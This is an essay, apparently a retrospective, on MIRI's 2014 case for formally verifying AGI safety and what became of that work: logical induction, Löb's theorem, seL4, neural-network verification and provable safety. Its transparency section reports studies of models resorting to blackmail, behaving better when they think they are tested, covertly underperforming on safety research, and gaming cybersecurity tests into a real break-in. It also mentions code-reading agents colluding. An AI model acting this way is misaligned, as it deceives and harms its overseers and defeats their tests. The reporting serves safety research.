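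Klein also said that if a system can have "truly unexpected behaviour", then by definition nobody can verify that it is safe, and people would have to deal with it more as they deal with other people. A proof has to cover all of a system's possible behaviour, but it doesn't have to predict that behaviour in detail. Programmers can prove that a chess program will never make an illegal move, even if every move it makes surprises them. Klein allowed for this when he said that systems which do their own reasoning could still be safe, provided that engineers can show the reasoning is sound and explore where it leads. For an AGI, engineers would also need a definition of what the system is allowed to do, as the rules of chess provide for a chess program, and verification tools don't supply one.

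### Learning from AI systems

MIRI's critics in the 2013 conversation favoured different alternatives. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, wanted to postpone the technical work because he expected the problem to be extremely hard. He thought better AI would itself be a tool for solving it, and that the right laboratory was one "where you're able to poke your AI". In the meantime he wanted MIRI to interest academics who worked on AI. Like Ord, he favoured an early start on building a field, but he wanted the theory to wait.

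Steinhardt did want technical work, but with different priorities. He was much more excited about how an AI could acquire a goal that its programmers can't write down than about the Löbian obstacle. He also doubted that engineers had to build safety in from the ground up, and thought they should rely less on formal proof and more on statistical guarantees. Yudkowsky answered that he trusted such guarantees only for cases that come from the same source as the ones tested. If a thousand draws from a barrel turn out well, the next draw from that barrel probably will too, but the guarantee doesn't extend to an AI that has become far more capable, because that is like drawing from a different barrel.

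His example, like one in the post, was an AI with the goal of making people smile. While it is weak, it can get smiles only by making people happy, and it passes ten thousand tests. Once it is powerful enough, it covers everything in smiley faces. Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, now chief executive of Anthropic, found this AI implausibly brittle. Steinhardt said the world changes all the time, so a system that couldn't cope with change would fail long before it became dangerous. Yudkowsky replied that this is true of beliefs but not of goals. A system with false beliefs makes bad predictions and either corrects itself or stops working, but nothing in the world contradicts a wrong goal. His reply explains how a system could become very capable and still have a bad goal, but it gives no reason to think programmers would fail to notice the goal along the way.

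Amodei was mainly interested in whether they would notice. He imagined an AI that sets out each step of a plan and its expected results, so that people can reject the plan. Yudkowsky thought the explanation might be too long to follow, or might hide something important under a harmless label. Amodei concluded that they disagreed about how hard transparency would be, and how much developers would care about it. Yudkowsky accepted part of this, saying that if safe AI turned out much easier than he expected, it would be because transparency was easier than he thought. People could investigate how hard transparency is by studying existing systems, and the post's list of verification projects begins with that question.

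A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post proposed going further by raising an early AGI like a child. Researchers would educate it in something like a preschool and evaluate it psychologically until its emotional and moral responses matched those of human children, and only then let it improve itself. The commenter expected its mind to be simple enough at that stage for people to audit it and rule out deception. This would be hard to achieve, because the same machine must be complex enough to have a child's moral responses and simple enough for people to read. According to the post, children also learn norms easily because of undocumented machinery in the brain, which a program educated in the same way may lack.

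Soares defended MIRI's preference for theory in *MIRI's Approach*, an essay on MIRI's site, calling testing "essential, but not sufficient". He described a 2002 experiment in which Bird and Layzell had a search program design a circuit that produces an oscillating signal. One design used the circuit board's tracks as a radio and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. Tests on a simulated board without radio waves would never have revealed this. The case is also good evidence for experiments, since the trick came to light on real hardware rather than through a theory of search.

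In his stronger argument, Soares asks what people would still be unable to do if the problem were far easier. Suppose a programmer has a computer the size of Jupiter and wants it to make as much diamond as possible. Known methods can, in principle, maximise a score by brute force. The computer tries every program, up to some size, as a hypothesis about where the score comes from, discards those that don't fit its observations, and picks the actions that the rest predict will score highest. But if the score comes from a box that the machine can open, the best plan is probably to open the box and change the score. To maximise diamond itself, the machine would have to find carbon atoms within its own model of the world, and go on finding them when new physics changes the model. Nobody knew how to write that program, and more computing power alone wouldn't solve the problem, though theorists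 might not solve it either.

In 2016 MIRI moved closer to its critics with a second research agenda. *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, a talk that MIRI published, summarises it. The agenda assumes that AGI will probably resemble the machine-learning systems of the time and may arrive within a couple of decades. It covers what would go wrong if those systems became much more powerful. For example, people might be unable to judge a system's work, or the system might seize control of its own reward signal. The agenda's eight research directions include ways to limit side effects and to make a system's actions easier for people to assess.

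One research direction is how a program should handle ambiguous examples. A classifier that has seen only house cats and dogs can't tell whether a lion is a cat, and ideally it would ask. In "Knows What It Knows" learning, a program keeps every model that fits the examples so far. If the models' answers to a new case are close enough, the program gives that answer. Otherwise, it asks a person and discards the models that the reply rules out. Suppose it starts with ten yes-or-no models and the replies are always correct. Each question eliminates at least one model, so it will ask at most nine questions. But this assumes that one of the ten models is right. If none is, the remaining models can all give the same wrong answer, and the program will give it without asking. MIRI was working on a version with a weaker assumption and had some promising early results.

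This agenda was still mostly theoretical and used machine learning as its model of what an AGI would be like. The talk contrasts it with *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, another 2016 agenda, which favoured problems that researchers could study with current methods and perhaps demonstrate in current systems.

### What a proof provides

Bensinger's view that proofs about an AGI would be only strong probabilistic evidence also drew an objection from a LessWrong commenter, who wrote that anyone who gets only probabilities is using the wrong formal methods. The commenter said that engineers can match every step of a program to a step of a proof and prove the compiler correct as well. The commenter thought engineers could in this way obtain an airtight proof that an AGI's goals would change only in specified ways. Another reader answered that the axioms might be inconsistent and that hardware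 can fail. The first replied that the standard axioms of set theory had lasted a century, and that engineers can make hardware errors as rare as they like.

John Rushby of the research institute SRI distinguishes between two probabilities in a way that resolves most of this, as Klein explained in his interview for MIRI. The first is the probability that the system is perfect, which means its designers captured every requirement and implemented it correctly. The second is the probability of physical failure, which can happen even to a perfect system if a part overheats or the machine is destroyed. Verification raises the first probability without changing the second.

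Suppose the specification or the proof has a 1% chance of containing a flaw, and a flawed system has a 10% chance of failing dangerously. The risk from flaws alone is then 0.1%. If the chance of a flaw would have been 20% without the proof, that risk would have been 2%. The proof therefore removes most of the danger when physical faults add very little, but if they add another 5%, it only reduces the total from about 7% to about 5%. Klein made the same point when he said that verification is most useful where people can describe the system and its requirements precisely.

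As the commenter said, a proof can leave very little doubt that a program meets its specification. But in 2014 nobody knew how to specify limits that would make an AGI's goals safe.

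## What happened to each line of work after 2014

### The mathematics of agents

MIRI's best-known result after 2014 came in *Logical Induction*, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016. The paper addresses logical uncertainty, the problem of how confident to be in a mathematical claim that nobody has yet proved or refuted. As Levine (2026) explains in *Math for AI safety*, the method treats each claim as a stock whose price is the claim's probability, while a slow process turns up more and more theorems. The prices count as reasonable if no trader with a fairly fast strategy can make unlimited profit at limited risk.

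Suppose the market keeps pricing tickets at 30 cents when each pays a dollar if some very distant digit of pi is a 7. The digits look random, so about one in ten should be a 7. A trader could sell a ticket on each of a long series of digits, taking in 30 cents a time and paying out 10 cents on average. To stop this trader from getting rich, the market has to lower its price to about 10 cents before anyone has worked out the digits. The published algorithm is far too slow to use, but it gives a precise way to assign probabilities to mathematical facts that nobody has worked out yet, which standard probability theory leaves out.

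Progress has been slower on the Löbian obstacle, which stops an agent that acts only on proofs from approving a successor that reasons as it does. Stuart Armstrong had pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning, but he didn't show that a probabilistic agent would trust its later selves. In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport sketch some results of this kind for "updateless" agents, which do whatever they would have wanted to commit to before learning what situation they were in.

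The simplest theorem covers an agent that chooses its whole plan of behaviour at once, and whose payoff depends only on what it does, not on how its code produces the behaviour. For every plan in which the agent rewrites its own code, another plan has the same outward behaviour without the rewriting, and therefore the same payoff. So the agent never gains by rewriting itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying, because an agent that settles everything in one calculation leaves no decisions to a later self that it would have to trust.

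An agent that decides one step at a time is more realistic, but its choices can work against each other. Suppose someone asks it twice to press a red or a green button, wiping its memory in between but telling it which turn it is on. Green both times pays $10, red both times pays $5, and a mixture pays nothing. If the agent thinks its other self will press red with probability p, then green is worth 10(1 − p) dollars and red is worth 5p, so it presses red whenever p is above two-thirds. It would do better to rewrite itself as an agent that always presses green. Demski and colleagues can prove that a step-by-step agent leaves its code alone if they assume that such traps don't occur, which they call a "bold and unjustifiable assumption". They then try narrower assumptions. By their own account, the results are sketches, and theorems like these are still far from offering much practical advice.

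*Working through a small tiling result* (2025) outlines another way for a program that accepts only provably safe successors to regain trust in itself. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), a newer work on self-improving AI, still treats the obstacle to such trust as a barrier to fully certifying a successor, and proposes only approximate trust over a limited period.

Löb's theorem has also turned out to be useful. Levine describes FairBot, a program that reads its opponent's code in a prisoner's dilemma and cooperates only if it can prove that the opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each one's cooperation depends on the other's. To see why, let P be the statement that both cooperate. If a proof of P exists, each program will find it and cooperate, so "if P is provable, then P" is itself provable. By Löb's theorem, P is then provable,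 so both programs cooperate.

When Bensinger wrote his post, researchers had this result only for programs with unlimited time to search for proofs. In 2019 Andrew Critch extended it to limited searches, using four assumptions about how efficiently a proof system can check its own proofs. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) replaces one of these assumptions with a proved bound. Nobody has a good estimate yet of how long a search the programs need. Levine also warns that AI agents could use their ability to read each other's code to collude against the people they work for.

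This is a respectable body of mathematics for a small group of researchers. But Muehlhauser had hoped the work would move from philosophy to mathematics to engineering, and it has not reached engineering. According to Levine, safety practice in 2026 relies on reading the text that models produce while they reason.

### MIRI's change of course

In 2017 MIRI began a separate, mostly unpublished programme to look for a new basis for AI that didn't depend on the usual way of training neural networks. MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* reports Soares's judgement that it had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. He didn't know whether to blame their execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory, and he still had some hope for the theory. He stopped partly because the work was going too slowly for the time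 he thought was left.

MIRI was still publishing on the theory of agents that Bensinger had promoted, so "largely failed" does not seem to be a verdict on that theory. *Embedded Agency* (2019) covered agents that are part of their world, a subject Bensinger had discussed earlier. In the same 2020 update, MIRI named two new mathematical frameworks as the year's most interesting public work.

MIRI later gave up most of this work for a different reason. At the start of 2024, MIRI (2024) announced that policy and communication would probably take priority over research. Its leaders had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and the public had taken their warnings more seriously than they expected. In a poll the previous autumn, MIRI's researchers gave a median estimate of nine years until AGI. One staff member dissented in a footnote, arguing that MIRI could contribute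 more through research in the longer run.

The Agent Foundations team left that June. In its newsletter, MIRI (2024) praised the team's "stellar work" but reported that Soares and Yudkowsky had become increasingly pessimistic about significant results "within the relevant timeframes". Bensinger, who still worked at MIRI, told a reader that the leadership didn't have enough hope in the research to keep supporting it, though he thought it was better for the research to exist. Demski, who had been on the team, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that he had been out of a job for a little over a month.

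Opinion inside MIRI remained favourable to the old work. During MIRI's first fundraiser in six years, an employee, speaking personally, called the Agent Foundations team "a slam dunk at the time" because its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency (MIRI, 2025). The employee also said that a research push in 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing. MIRI still supports a small amount of technical research, but it now says on its website that its efforts "failed to prevent the current emergency". It wants all AI development to stop until someone has solved the alignment problem, which is how to make AI's goals match human ones. In December 2026, MIRI's newest posts were about governance and public outreach.

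MIRI gave up on the theory of agents because it expected the results to come too late, not because it had found the theory wrong. It has said much less about whether developers ever used the theory, and there is little sign that they did. Soares and Fallenstein had chosen problems they expected almost any advanced AI to raise. Companies then built their systems by training neural networks, which have no written-down goal and don't act on proofs. With more time, MIRI might have produced better theorems that were no easier to apply to such systems.

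### Verification of vehicles and neural networks

Verification had a clearer practical success, in protecting an existing helicopter from cyberattacks. In 2012 the US military research agency DARPA started the High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme to find out whether formal methods could protect real vehicles from hackers. One test vehicle was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly itself. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (Klein et al., 2018) describes a flight in Arizona in February 2017 during which rogue camera software and a virus from a USB stick attacked the mission computer. The attacks compromised some subsystems, but the aircraft continued to operate safely.

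The engineers moved much of the helicopter's software into separate compartments on top of seL4, the kernel Klein's team had proved correct, so that an attacker who took over one compartment could not get out of it. They had not verified all the helicopter's software. Klein's log-file filter used the same approach on a smaller scale. The kernel's proof covers the isolation between compartments, but it doesn't guarantee that the software inside them works correctly, so the navigation software could still fly the helicopter to the wrong place.

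Neural networks are harder to verify, partly because they have no obvious compartments. Researchers have mostly limited themselves to verifying that small changes to an input, such as slightly brighter pixels in a photograph of a stop sign, never change the network's answer. Suppose one unit in the network computes 2x − y, where x can lie anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6 and y from 0.1 to 0.3. Its output must then lie between 0.5 and 1.1. A verification tool calculates ranges like these layer by layer. If the lowest possible score for "stop sign" is higher than the highest possible score for anything else, no change within the allowed input ranges can alter the answer.

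The ranges get too wide over many layers, because a simple calculation treats values that rise and fall together as independent. The tool then has to split the problem into smaller cases, and each round of splitting can double the number of cases. The lift with 60 variables involved the same kind of growth.

A tool of this type, α,β-CROWN, won the international neural network verification competition every year from 2021 to 2025. The competition's test problems have included an image classifier with about 138 million parameters, a large advance on what was possible in 2014, but the largest open language models had reached a trillion parameters by 2025. Even if the tools could handle models that large, they would need an exact statement of the property to verify. "The label stays the same" is easy to state exactly, but nobody has an equally exact way to write "the model does not mislead its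 programmers".

### Provable safety and AI-written proofs

In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro went much further than Bensinger, arguing that only proof could guarantee human control of AGI and that AI would soon make proof practical. Finding a proof can be extremely hard, but checking one is mechanical, so people could accept a proof from an AI they didn't trust. Tegmark and Omohundro wanted hardware that would run a program only if it came with a proof that the program met certain requirements. They hoped that interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally, would let engineers extract what a network had learned and rewrite it as a program they could verify.

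Andrew Dickson (2024) objected in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs are about symbols, not the physical world. Proving that an AI will never cause some physical harm requires an accurate model of everything relevant to that harm. Dickson thought that the threats people worry about most are too complex to model this way, and that nobody could measure the world precisely enough to fill in the model. The lift's jammed door sensor is a much smaller example of the same problem. The objection is strong against any promise that an AGI will be harmless, but much weaker against more modest uses of proof, such as keeping an attacker inside one compartment of a helicopter.

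The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) took a middle course with its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, which began in 2024. The programme aimed to place a verified "gatekeeper" between an AI and a particular task, such as balancing an electricity grid. The gatekeeper would check the AI's actions against a mathematical model of that task, which is far smaller than a model of the world. In late 2025 ARIA dropped its plan to fund a new organisation for the machine-learning side and shifted its effort to the mathematical tools.

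Tegmark and Omohundro have been right about the effort that proofs require. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, which he had found with the company's AI model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the day after its release (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Klein's team had needed years of human work to verify a kernel of 10,000 lines.

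To trust the result, people had to make sure that Lean was checking the right statement, but they didn't have to read 17 million lines. The statement takes only a few lines, and mathematicians have known what it means since 1859. Software rarely comes with a statement that short and well understood. Levine imagines an AI tool for proving inequalities that produces a flawless formal proof of something weaker than the mathematician meant. Similarly, an AI could design a lift that never moves at all and quickly prove that it never moves with its doors open.

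Specifications are easier to improve when proofs take little time and effort. Engineers can add a requirement, see within hours that it rules out every useful design, and try another. But someone still has to notice when a design meets the specification and is useless, such as a transport system that never takes its passengers anywhere, and that could be much harder with an AGI.

### Transparency and deception

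Tools for inspecting AI systems, the first project on Bensinger's verification list, have improved a great deal but don't yet give people what he wanted from them. Nick Cammarata (2026), of the interpretability company Goodfire, disputes the long-standard view that a single neuron in a network mixes unrelated concepts. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he estimates that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main job, if positive and negative activations count separately. Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026) similarly found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. These results suggest that networks are more readable than they looked, but knowing what each part responds to is still far from knowing why the whole system did something. Muehlhauser had the same worry about rule-based programs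 once they reach 100,000 rules. Levine calls current AI "illegible" because even its engineers often can't follow its thinking except through the reasoning it writes out, and newer models can increasingly reason without writing anything.

Researchers have since tested Bensinger's worry that a program might act safe to pass an inspection. Lynch and colleagues (2025), in Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, put models in a fictional company where they could resort to blackmail. Claude Opus 4 did so in about 55% of runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of runs where it wrote that it was being tested. This correlation doesn't show that the belief changed the behaviour, because something else about a run could have affected both. To test the belief's effect directly, Schoen and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, edited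 models' reasoning. Models covertly broke rules less often when their reasoning mentioned a test, and more often when the researchers removed such mentions.

Unlike a lift controller, the models behaved differently under inspection, which makes testing less reliable, as Bensinger warned. But these findings don't show that the models behaved well in order to pass. Training may simply have taught them to behave better in certain situations, without their having a longer-term plan. The effect is the same for someone relying on the test results, but a model with such a plan would be much harder to correct.

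A finding from November 2026 is less like what Bensinger described. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model sometimes did worse work on safety research without saying so. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was framed as safety research and about 16% when it was framed as capabilities research. An earlier model had shown essentially no gap. The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the tasks, though OpenAI did not find the exact cause. OpenAI thought an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of them. As in Bensinger's case, the model left its users with a false belief, but the belief was about its effort, and the model made itself look less capable rather than safer.

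The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, is closer in one respect. Levine notes that hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of hacking the site, which they got from another agent rather than a person. OpenAI describes the break-in as a by-product of its models' attempts to solve cybersecurity tests. The models tried to do well on the tests by means the designers never intended, much like the machine in Bensinger's example, which finds its own ways of producing pictures of smiles. However, they were pursuing a good score rather than a reputation for being safe.

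### The time available

In 2014, Bensinger wrote that AGI appeared to be decades away, which agreed with the expert survey that Ord cited that summer. The next few years gave little reason to revise this estimate, but progress after that was very fast. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, notes that AI passed the bar exam in March 2023, reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2024 and gold a year later, and then began finding new flaws in software. By 2025, MIRI's *The Problem* would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two.

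In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had met its goal of an automated "research intern" and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028, less than fourteen years after Bensinger's post. This target matters for MIRI's plans because Soares and Fallenstein thought that people should solve some of the problems before handing research over to AI. However, OpenAI may miss this target, and an automated researcher need not be an AGI in Bensinger's sense.

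If safety needed ten results in sequence, each taking two years, a team that started on the day of the post would have finished the sixth in August 2026. It would finish the seventh in August 2028, five months after OpenAI's target, and would still have three left.
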